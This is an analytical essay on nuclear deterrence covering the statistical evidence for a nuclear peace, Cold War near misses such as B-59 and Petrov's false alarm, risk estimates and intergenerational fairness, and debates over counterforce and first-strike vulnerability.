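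Braumoeller was most alarmed by how easily wars grow. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that if states fight 50 wars in a century, there is about a 13 percent chance that one of those wars will kill more than one percent of the world's population in battle. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, agreed that war had not declined during the Cold War, but was more hopeful about the years since 2003. He thought they were the longest period without a war between states since before Napoleon, unless the fighting between Russia and Ukraine counted as one. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that period in 2022.

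*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues) found that large wars since 1946 became large mainly because the fighting intensified, rather than because they started out intense or lasted long. If nuclear weapons stopped wars from escalating, they could therefore save many lives even without preventing any wars.

### Pairs of nuclear states

In "Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis" (2009), the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states year by year from 1885 to 2000, controlling for factors such as distance, relative power, democracy and trade. He found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, and more likely when only one did.

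In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller reported that earlier work implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (2013), they had traced this overestimate to a computational error. Estimates this large typically appear when a dataset contains no wars between nuclear states. A standard model then fits the data better the larger the effect it assumes, so there is no best estimate, and the computer stops at some enormous number.

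Using more suitable methods, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs, and no more or less likely to have minor clashes. When only one state had nuclear weapons, minor clashes were more common but war was not. They thought the extra clashes happened because countries expand their interests after getting the bomb.

Nuclear weapons could still deter war despite their result. Most pairs of countries never fight, and few pairs have both had nuclear weapons, so even a strong deterrent effect might have prevented only one or two wars in the whole dataset. The count can also change by one or two wars depending on how researchers classify conflicts. The Correlates of War database counts Kargil as a war. Reiter and his colleagues list the Soviet Union as a participant in the Korean War, where its pilots secretly fought Americans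 after both countries had tested atomic bombs. Both governments kept quiet about the air battles, which made it easier to limit the fighting.

### Safety at the top, fighting below

In 1965, Glenn Snyder suggested why nuclear weapons might prevent large wars but not small ones. If two governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, either can start a limited conventional war without much fear that it will become nuclear. Strategists call this idea the stability-instability paradox.

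Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance has the opposite effect, because governments will avoid even small fights if they think these could get out of control. In the mathematical model in Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), conventional war becomes far less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. If that is right, protecting nuclear forces from a first strike makes nuclear war less likely but border wars more likely. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly, a form of conflict missing from earlier datasets.

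The first serious fighting on land between two nuclear powers began on 2 March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. China attacked even though the Soviet Union had roughly ten thousand nuclear warheads, while China had at most a few dozen and no missile that could reach Moscow. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously, and border talks began in October.

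The Soviet arsenal therefore did not prevent the ambush, but it probably helped bring China to the negotiating table. What stopped a Soviet attack is less clear. Waltz would emphasise that a few Chinese bombs might have survived one. But Mueller cites the Soviet historian Roy Medvedev, who described Soviet fears of war with a poorly armed but enormous and fanatical country. Invading China would have been a dreadful prospect even if China had had no nuclear weapons.

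India and Pakistan are a better comparison, because they fought over Kashmir both before and after they had nuclear weapons. In 1965 Pakistan sent infiltrators and then tanks into Indian-held Kashmir, and India responded by invading Pakistan and advancing towards Lahore. About 7,000 soldiers died. In the winter of 1998–99, months after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied the heights above Kargil. This time India fought to recover its own side of the line and ordered its aircraft not to cross it. India lost about 500 soldiers.

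Pakistan's generals seem to have expected nuclear weapons to stop India from widening the war, which fits the paradox. They were right, but Pakistan still lost the heights. India also held back because it was winning where it was fighting and wanted foreign support, and because Pakistan's prime minister agreed to withdraw after President Clinton pressed him to. Reiter credits American mediation with limiting escalation in South Asia in 1999 and 2002.

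The fighting of May 2025 went further. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The two air forces fought, the countries attacked each other with drones and missiles, and on 10 May India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one near the army's headquarters. A ceasefire followed that day. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the attack at Pahalgam or India's attacks on Pakistan's heartland, but neither army invaded, and the fighting lasted four days.

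India had also bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019, so it has accepted more risk in each of these confrontations since Kargil. Indian leaders may have learned how far they can safely go, but they can't be sure, because Pakistan has deliberately left unclear what would make it use nuclear weapons.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the hardest of the four cases for Mueller's explanation. Few countries remember the Second World War as intensely as Russia does, but its leaders were dissatisfied and expected a quick victory, so they attacked. They chose a country that had no nuclear weapons and did not belong to NATO. In 2015, in the essay on Engelsberg Ideas, Lawrence Freedman had already observed that Russia had used force against Georgia and Ukraine but had only made menacing noises towards Estonia, a NATO member.

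The behaviour of NATO governments is even stronger evidence. Several had fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991, and the alliance had bombed Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, though neither Kuwait nor Kosovo was a member. But in 2022 President Biden refused to send troops to Ukraine or enforce a no-fly zone, and said that a direct conflict with Russia would be a third world war. Russia's conventional forces were struggling against Ukraine alone, so they can hardly explain that much caution.

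Russia's nuclear threats did not stop NATO countries from arming Ukraine, though they probably slowed deliveries of tanks and long-range missiles. The threats also did not keep Ukraine from attacking Russian territory. Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. Russia, for its part, did not openly attack the depots in Poland through which Ukraine's weapons passed.

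### How much restraint the record supports

In all four conflicts, nuclear weapons did more to limit the fighting than to prevent it. The evidence for this is weakest for the 1969 conflict and strongest for Ukraine and Kargil, where governments showed restraint that they or others had not shown against opponents without nuclear weapons.

It is harder to say how many great-power wars nuclear weapons have prevented, but Siverson and Ward's figures allow a rough estimate. From 1816 to 1913, pairs of great powers coexisted for a combined 1,476 years, and seven of those pairs went to war, or one for every 211 years. Between 1949 and 2000, pairs in which both powers had nuclear weapons coexisted for a combined 421 years. At the earlier rate, about two of these pairs would have gone to war, but none openly did. If that rate still applied, the chance of no wars would be about 14 percent.

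A baseline that included the two world wars would predict several more wars, and luck would then be a poor explanation for their absence. But those two wars would make up most of the count, and the pairs of powers that fought in them were hardly independent of one another. Nuclear weapons may have prevented a couple of great-power wars, or several, or none if Mueller is right. Zero seems the least likely of these given how NATO behaved in 2022, though that judgement rests on one case.

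Even a strong restraining effect might not last. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the 77 years since then have passed without a nuclear war. If the risk had been one percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 46 percent. Even at 3.8 percent a year, the chance would have been about 5 percent. The record therefore rules out only a very high average risk, and a risk well below that would still make nuclear war likely within a few centuries. Narrowing the range requires examining how close the world came to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis and false alarms.

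## The objection that nuclear peace has been luck

Some of the Americans closest to nuclear decisions did not believe anyone had been fully in control. Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, said decades later that "we lucked out". Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state whom President Kennedy consulted during the crisis, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". General Lee Butler, who commanded US strategic nuclear forces at the end of the Cold War, spoke of divine providence.

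In *Schelling, la dissuasion et la chance* (Pelopidas, Frozel Barros and Motta, 2019), an interview about deterrence theory, the French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas complains that scholars quote these remarks but still describe the crises as well-managed risks. He thinks one reason is that security scholars are expected to give governments useful advice, and attributing the outcome to luck leaves them with no policy to recommend.

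Waltz offered deterrence as a lasting replacement for a world state. Governments can hope to keep avoiding nuclear war if they have done so by controlling their weapons and acting with restraint. But if they were also lucky, the peace so far is a poor guide to the next century.

### What counts as luck

Pelopidas calls an outcome lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control or if control alone would not have secured it. In an interview with CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, he contrasted such cases with those in which perfect control explains why no unwanted explosion happened. Sometimes a person prevents a disaster by breaking the rules, or a machine failure prevents a launch even though everyone followed them. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a European Union summary of his research project, reports that both breaches of protocol and technical failures have helped to avert catastrophes.

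Luck in this sense is different from low probability. A surgeon who saves a patient with an operation that usually fails may owe the result mostly to skill. Someone who plays Russian roulette once with a six-chamber revolver will probably live, but he is still lucky to live, because he had no control over which chamber came up. So even if a historian shows that nuclear war was unlikely in October 1962, luck may still have played a part in avoiding it.

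Even well-managed deterrence can depend partly on luck. Matthew Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, compares deterrence with flying. Passengers who land safely are largely right to credit the pilot and the aircraft's design. But even well-run airlines have occasional crashes, so every safe landing also owes something to luck.

This definition of luck can be too broad. Hardly anything is under perfect control, so by that standard almost every success is partly lucky. The word is most useful for asking what stopped a particular danger and whether anyone could count on the same thing to stop it again.

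### October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull. On 24 October the US government told Moscow that its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges as a signal to surface. The captains later said they never received the message.

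American ships cornered one of the submarines, B-59, on 27 October. Vadim Orlov, who led its radio intercept team, describes the chase in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was above 45 degrees Celsius, and officers were fainting in the bad air while charges exploded beside the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He ordered the nuclear torpedo readied and shouted that the war might already have started. Then he calmed down, consulted both the brigade's chief of staff, Vasili Arkhipov, and the political officer, and decided to surface.

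Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, reported by the National Security Archive (2022), American aircraft startled Savitsky on the conning tower, and he thought they were attacking. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

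Neither Orlov nor Ketov was on the conning tower. Arkhipov was, but he did not mention his own part in his only public talk on the subject, in 1997. He described searchlights, planes 20 or 30 metres overhead and more than 300 cannon shells fired past the submarine, and raised the possibility that a captain could have dived by instinct and concluded that he was at war. None of these accounts includes the vote described in popular retellings, in which three officers vote on whether to fire and Arkhipov alone refuses.

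The witnesses were recalling events decades later, and the naval officers among them had reasons to protect the fleet's reputation. Still, they agree that an exhausted captain with a nuclear weapon was under great pressure and out of contact with his government. If Ketov is right, a blocked stairway helped prevent a nuclear attack, which is luck by any definition. Firing the torpedo would not have made general nuclear war certain, because Kennedy would still have had to choose a response, but he would have been choosing it after a nuclear attack on American sailors.

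The same day, an American U-2 spy plane returning from the North Pole strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 that day without asking Moscow, killing its pilot.

Kennedy's military chiefs were urging him to bomb and invade Cuba. Soviet nuclear warheads had been there since 4 October, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, could have used the short-range weapons against an invasion on his own authority. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* concludes that he probably could not, because the argument that he could relies on draft instructions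 that nobody signed or sent. American marines landing in Cuba would have depended on that conclusion being right, and on Pliyev obeying his orders while they attacked him.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow has studied the Cuban missile crisis by asking what would have followed if particular events had gone differently. *Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow and Pelopidas 2023) concludes that the risk of runaway escalation was higher than scholars generally assume. This method is good at finding places where a small change could have mattered, but less good at showing how probable the worst outcome was, because someone who trusts Kennedy and Khrushchev can always imagine them finding another way out.

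### Scares in 1983 and 1995

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was standing in for a colleague at a Soviet missile-warning centre when the screens showed one American missile, and eventually five. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that an American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, and investigators later blamed the alarm on sunlight reflecting off clouds.

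Some experts now say that Petrov simply followed procedure. Pelopidas thinks this is half true. Petrov did use his judgement, but making up his mind took some of the eight or so minutes that Soviet leaders would have had to decide on a response. He also doubted Soviet equipment, which nobody had trained him to do. His superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log properly.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have retaliated on a satellite warning alone. A few minutes later, ground radars would have shown no missiles. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union had a second safeguard and did not depend on who was on duty. But that safeguard would have required frightened leaders to wait for the radars while the time to launch their own missiles ran out.

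Six weeks later, in an exercise called Able Archer 83, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response, since doing so might have frightened Moscow further. A secret review for the president in 1990 found that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Their conduct closely fits Pelopidas's definition, but only if there was a real danger to avert. The historian Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never thought NATO was about to attack.

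The Norwegian rocket incident of 25 January 1995 was probably the least dangerous of these scares. Scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews saw what could have been a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but nobody had told the crews. Officers activated the briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear strike, but within minutes they could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin himself announced that the briefcase had been activated for the first time, and sceptics suspected that he wanted to look commanding during an unpopular war in Chechnya. A single rocket did not look much like a surprise attack in a year of good relations, though the same radar track would have looked much worse during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

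### Sagan and the normal accident

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) explains why such things keep happening. He took his main idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Perrow argued that serious accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody has foreseen and in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. More optimistic scholars, known as high reliability theorists, replied that an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if it puts safety first, installs backups, trains constantly and learns from mistakes.

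Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces, a case that should have favored the optimists. The military had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and no accidental war had happened. He still found many failures. On 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at a base in Wisconsin signaled nuclear-armed interceptors to launch, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, because someone had been running a training tape when a satellite came over the horizon.

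Backups sometimes added to the danger. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if contact with the station was lost, the crew could check whether the Soviet Union had bombed it. In January 1968 a B-52 on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the plane had hit the radar, the Air Force would have lost both the station and the aircraft meant to check on it. Sagan also found that officers played down such errors to protect their units and careers, which made the errors harder to learn from.

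Waltz replied that an accident does not by itself start a war, because someone still has to decide to fire, and that leaders have stepped back in every crisis so far. Craig quotes him as telling Sagan that "nobody but an idiot" would fail to see the sense of finding a way out. Schelling had argued much the same in 1960, writing that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war."

This is a good answer to the bear. Several people would have had to make further mistakes before those interceptors could start a war, and Sagan did not show that they would have. It is a weaker answer to B-59, where the decision might have fallen to a submarine captain short of oxygen. Heads of government also rely on warning systems when they decide. If a leader launches because he wrongly believes that missiles are on the way, he has made a decision, but the accident is the main cause of it.

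### What 77 quiet years can show

Waltz often pointed out that the pessimists had been wrong before. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "statistical fact" that nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Waltz remarked that fifty-odd years was apparently "not a long enough run" to confirm that deterrence is stable. *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (Rendall 2007) argues that fifty-odd years is in fact too short, and the arithmetic supports this.

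The table shows the chance of avoiding nuclear war over the 77 years since the first Soviet test and over the next 100 years, for several constant levels of yearly risk.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years | Chance of none in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 61% |
| 1% | 46% | 37% |
| 2% | 21% | 13% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 2% |

The 3.8 percent row marks the limit of what the record can exclude by the usual statistical standard, which rejects a hypothesis if it gave the observed result less than a 5 percent chance. The record favours the lower figures, but not by much. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely should now think the lower figure about twice as likely, but would still see a 27 percent chance of nuclear war in the next century.

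The real risk has surely varied. It was higher in October 1962 than in 1995, and it may have fallen as governments learned. Rendall reports a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin, in which an annual risk of one percent that shrinks by a fifth every year adds up to less than 5 percent over all future time. Even with a slower decline, in which the risk started at one percent and halved every 25 years, the total would be limited to about 31 percent. Rendall objects that realists have the least reason to expect the risk to keep falling, since they think rivalry among states never ends. This is a fair point against Waltz, though his theory leaves some room for a falling risk because he expected fear to make leaders more careful.

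There is some evidence that close calls make leaders more cautious. *What Luck Has to Do With It*, a study of the two scares of 1983, finds that they can, and Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a hot line within a year of the Cuban crisis. But this caution can fade. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas 2017) finds that overconfidence in the control of nuclear crises is especially acute in France. Rendall compares governments with the NASA officials who grew relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle after many successful flights, until *Challenger* broke up in 1986.

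### How to read a near miss

Nuclear wars are too rare for researchers to estimate their probability by counting them, so some count the events that could lead to one. Engineers do this for nuclear power stations by estimating how often each part fails and combining the results. Martin Hellman, an American engineer, argues for applying the same method to deterrence. He grants that this is harder because crises vary in severity, whereas a cooling pump either works or fails.

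In a 2008 paper, Hellman counted three events in fifty years that might have set off a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and assumed that one in three such events would. He gave each crisis a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and used the same range for the chance that such use would grow into a full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war between 0.02 and 0.5 percent.

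The first numbers come from history, but the last two are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. Even people who sat through the same meetings guessed differently. Kennedy put the chance of war in October 1962 at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later suggested that it might have been as high as one in a hundred. Averaged over 77 years, that one crisis adds about 0.4 percent to the annual risk of war using Kennedy's lower figure, or about 0.01 percent using Bundy's.

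Near misses therefore add information about how often danger arises, but people can also read them as evidence that the safeguards work, since none led to war. Weiner (2023) observes that arguments for deterrence often assume that leaders have practised brinkmanship skilfully and that their skill explains the absence of war. The sample is much too small to support this assumption. If a nuclear war could have started on five occasions, surviving all five excludes, at 95 percent confidence, only a chance of war above 45 percent on each. Surviving twenty would exclude only a chance above 14 percent.

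How reassuring a near miss is depends on what stopped it. A second radar that corrects a false alarm is a reason for confidence, because somebody designed that safeguard and can maintain it. By this test, the 1995 alarm is mildly reassuring. Ketov's version of the B-59 incident is frightening, even though it also ended without a shot, because the outcome depended on a man happening to get stuck in a stairway.

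The list is also incomplete. B-59's commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962, and the story stayed secret for more than thirty years. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have released almost nothing about their accidents.

Observer selection is another problem. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, only people in histories without such a war can study the question, so they will find an unbroken peace and near misses that all ended well, however high the risk was. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, argues that scholarship on nuclear weapons has a similar bias towards survival.

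This selection effect weakens the evidence from survival, but it does not make the 3.8 percent limit worthless. Most nuclear wars would leave plenty of people alive to write about them, so the absence of even a small one is real evidence. Some philosophers also reject the extreme view that survival tells survivors nothing about the risk they faced. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he would be foolish not to wonder whether they meant to miss. People who have lived through the nuclear age can likewise reason that the risk was probably not enormous. Selection does more damage to the claim that near misses prove the system safe, because if they had ended badly, there might be no one here to count them.

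### A threat that needs luck to work

Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance makes it difficult for deterrence theorists to deny that luck plays a part, because such a threat works only if events could get out of control. If each government knew that the other had perfect control, it would have nothing to fear from a confrontation except a deliberate choice to go to war, which it did not expect the other to make. If a confrontation like the one imagined over West Berlin really carried a one-in-fifty risk, 35 of them would carry a combined risk of about one in two.

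Pelopidas describes deterrence as a promise to retaliate if a rival attacks and a promise not to attack if the rival behaves. Schelling's kind of threat makes the first promise more believable because the government gives up some control, but that loss of control could also make it break the second. Pelopidas thinks Schelling hid this difficulty by treating chance as a limited risk that leaders could estimate and use, and by setting aside purely accidental escalation. Even a skilful negotiator cannot raise the risk of war from one percent to two with any precision if he does not know that one of his opponent's submarines has a nuclear torpedo.

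Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, count loss of self-control as a source of risk alongside accidents. A leader who has decided not to fire may change his mind in fear or anger, as Savitsky apparently nearly did. That possibility also makes threats more credible.

A defender of deterrence could reply that the rival only has to believe in the danger. Brodie wrote that the prediction matters more than the fact, so governments might keep their weapons under excellent control while letting others worry. But they would have to hide how good their safeguards were, and sharing safety measures with rivals, as both superpowers sometimes did, would weaken the threat. A better reply is that Schelling's argument covers only part of deterrence. A government considering an all-out attack has to fear deliberate retaliation, which doesn't depend on an accident. Chance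 matters most when governments use nuclear risk to protect allies or win a dispute, so they can rely less on luck by having fewer crises.

### Who bears the risk

Even a very small risk of nuclear war raises a question of fairness, which Rendall put to the optimists in 2007. If Waltz is right that nuclear weapons make great-power war much less likely, people alive now get most of the benefit, because they will probably die before deterrence fails. Later generations will live with the consequences of the war that follows. In his 2022 paper Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded" good, like fossil fuels.

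His argument is strongest when the yearly risk is low. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, someone with fifty years left to live has about a 5 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war, and nearly all of the danger falls on people not yet born. At 1 percent, the chance is about 40 percent, and people alive today are mostly risking their own lives. So Waltz cannot answer the objection by insisting that the risk is tiny, unless it is small enough for the peace to last until something better replaces deterrence.

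Rendall asks what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700. He thinks they would refuse to rely on thousands of nuclear weapons, because the benefits might last a century or two while the damage might last for millennia. The political scientist Joseph Nye had argued that future people would also want liberty, and that preserving it is worth some risk. Rendall replies that political ideals come and go much faster than a ruined planet would recover, and asks whether the Crusaders would have been entitled to risk a nuclear holocaust for Jerusalem.

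The comparison leaves out a possible benefit to later generations. If the optimists are right, deterrence prevents great-power wars that might have killed those generations' ancestors and destroyed much that they value. Rendall would say that this benefit cannot outweigh a thermonuclear war that wrecks the climate, and he is probably right if such a war is coming. His case therefore depends on the claim that the risk will not fall far enough, and the record can neither establish nor refute that claim.

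He recommends that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals to about 200 warheads each, so that a war would do less lasting harm. He does not call for immediate disarmament because, like Waltz, he fears that nuclear states would rearm during a conflict. Like Morgenthau, he thinks full disarmament would require an international government able to enforce it. But states value their sovereignty more than disarmament, and each generation has a selfish reason to leave the problem to the next as long as war seems likely to come after its own time.

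## Whether states can escape mutual vulnerability

Waltz and Jervis treated mutual vulnerability as a fact that no government could change. If they were wrong, deterrence protects the weaker of two rivals only until the stronger can destroy the weaker's weapons or stop them in flight, and the case for a world state returns. Governments have sought this ability since the 1950s, mainly through counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities.

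### A model of an American first strike

In two 2006 articles, *The End of MAD?* and *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States had nearly escaped mutual vulnerability. They modeled a surprise American attack on Russia by computer, using standard unclassified formulas. They assigned the most accurate warheads to the hardest targets, the fastest-arriving ones to the forces that could react most quickly, and at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system. Because Russia's radars had a gap towards the Pacific, its leaders might not have known about an attack from there until the warheads exploded.

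Lieber and Press modeled an American attack on Russia that used 2,890 nuclear weapons against 799 targets. It had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held when they assumed that the American weapons were 20 percent less accurate or only 70 percent reliable, or that the Russian silos were 50 percent harder.

Much of this was due to Russian neglect. Missile submarines went on 60 patrols in 1990 but only about two a year after 2000, and most of the time all nine were in port. The mobile missiles rarely left their bases. China was even more exposed, with 18 intercontinental missiles that took about two hours to fuel. Lieber and Press said that Russia could no longer count on being able to retaliate, though they did not say that an American attack was likely, or that one would be sure to work.

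In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters, James Wirtz replied that Lieber and Press's assumptions had decided their result. An American president would have a reason to gamble on a first strike only in a grave crisis, when Russia would be sending its submarines to sea and scattering its mobile missiles. The attack might work in quiet times, but nobody would want to launch it then. Lieber and Press answered that Russia was unlikely to count on having time to prepare, since Germany had caught it by surprise in June 1941.

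Wirtz's point holds for Russia but not for China, which could not have saved its few missiles even with warning. Yet the United States never attacked them. Tom Sauer, another critic, noted that China had lived with this imbalance since the mid-1960s, and he thought a single accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough to deter. Lieber and Press called this too optimistic, because Germany, Britain and Japan all risked far more than one city in the world wars. But those governments mostly did not foresee what they would lose, and Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make the loss obvious. Lieber and Press's better example is American planning in the 1950s. The United States intended to answer a Soviet invasion of Europe with an all-out nuclear attack, although its leaders were never certain of escaping retaliation.

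### What accuracy and sensors have changed

Lieber and Press argued more generally in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that technology was making it harder for governments to protect their nuclear weapons by hardening or hiding them. Governments have also protected their weapons by having many of them, but arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War. Lieber and Press summarised their argument in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*.

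A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. The table applies these figures to a field of 200 silos, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left on average, 1985 | Silos left on average, 2017 | Chance that none is left, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
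| 1 | 182 | 20 | almost nil |
| 2 | 166 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 | 82% |

Better accuracy also makes it more practical to aim several warheads at one silo. In the past, a warhead that exploded wide of its target could destroy or deflect the next one without destroying the silo. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that Lieber and Press expect modern warheads to fail sometimes but not to miss, so a second warhead can make up for a failure. An attacker can also use smaller warheads and explode them high enough to avoid fallout. That would kill far fewer civilians and might make an attack more tempting.

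The table also shows why a good model may not persuade a president. Two warheads per silo would destroy 99 percent of the missiles, but there would still be an 87 percent chance that at least one survived. With three per silo, the attacker would need 600 warheads and would still face nearly a one-in-five chance of retaliation. These figures leave out submarines and mobile missiles.

The evidence that hidden weapons are vulnerable is weaker. During parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, so this part of the Soviet second-strike force was much less secure than most theorists supposed. But Ludvik points out that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on those old cases, so they could not show how vulnerable submarines are now. They also mapped how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but acknowledged in a footnote that the result does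 not apply to countries as big as Russia or China. Small nuclear powers have always been vulnerable in this way. Several stronger enemies have considered disarming one, but according to Ludvik none did so in a crisis.

### Why the arms race went on

If the nuclear stalemate was secure, the superpowers wasted a great deal of money trying to break it. Waltz blamed folly, but in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Lieber and Press explain the spending as sensible. They argue that no government could be sure how many surviving weapons would be enough to deter or whether a stalemate would last, and that a stalemate did not protect allies from conventional attack. In a summary for the Statecraft Lab, they note that even the Soviet Union needed more than a decade of arms racing to build a force that could reliably retaliate against the United States.

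This view helps explain the size of the arsenals. Leitenberg (2026), in a history of American counterforce, notes that it is relatively easy to set a level of damage that ought to deter any government, because the number of cities and factories to hit is stable. Counterforce, which targets the rival's weapons, has no such limit, since every missile the rival builds is another target. Critics called the Cold War arsenals irrational because a few hundred warheads could have destroyed the other side's cities. Lieber and Press replied that planners also wanted to destroy the other side's forces, which by the late Cold War would have taken more warheads than either superpower had.

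Brendan Green's history of American policy in the 1970s, *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), partly supports them. Green found that American officials believed the balance was less stable than the theory held. They thought better technology could give them an advantage, and they used arms control to help. Agreed limits on the number of launchers restrained the Soviet Union where it was doing well, and left the United States free to compete in accuracy and in hunting submarines. But Green also traces President Carter's turn towards nuclear war-fighting plans to new American readings of Soviet doctrine and civil defence, not to any new Soviet weapon. That fits Waltz's view at least as well, because the officials were reacting to what they thought the Soviets believed.

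Waltz expected leaders to ignore such plans in a real crisis. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether a surprise attack could still disarm the Soviet Union. He cared about the answer, but he did not attack. Lieber and Press argue that American nuclear superiority forced the Soviets to back down over Berlin and then over Cuba. The Cuban case is weak evidence, since Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey in return. They are more convincing when they cite Soviet accounts that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to escape that superiority. If those accounts are correct, Waltz was right that leaders would shrink from a first strike, but wrong to think that seeking the ability to launch one does little harm.

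In "Should the United States Reject MAD?" (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter examined whether the United States should pursue damage limitation, which means destroying a rival's weapons or shooting them down to reduce the harm its retaliation could do. They concluded that the United States should not attempt this against China. It would gain little protection because China could afford to restore its ability to retaliate. The attempt would also convince Beijing that American intentions were hostile and add to the pressure to escalate in a crisis.

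Destroying most of a large nuclear force would do little to free a state from deterrence. If a country has 500 warheads that can reach the United States and an attack destroys 95 percent of them, 25 remain. A president unwilling to lose one city over Taiwan would still be deterred by those 25. Saving some cities would matter enormously once a war had started, which is the best reason to seek damage limitation, but seeking it also makes that war more likely.

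### The balance in 2026

China has done what Glaser and Fetter expected. It has built about 320 new silos in its northern deserts, put missile submarines on patrol and fielded longer-range mobile missiles. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Sauer had predicted that neither China nor Russia would respond to American primacy, while Lieber and Press had predicted that both would. Lieber and Press were right about China, whose buildup made the primacy they described temporary. Russia also recovered. Lieber and Press reported forecasts that it might have as few as 150 intercontinental missiles by 2010, but it still has more than 300.

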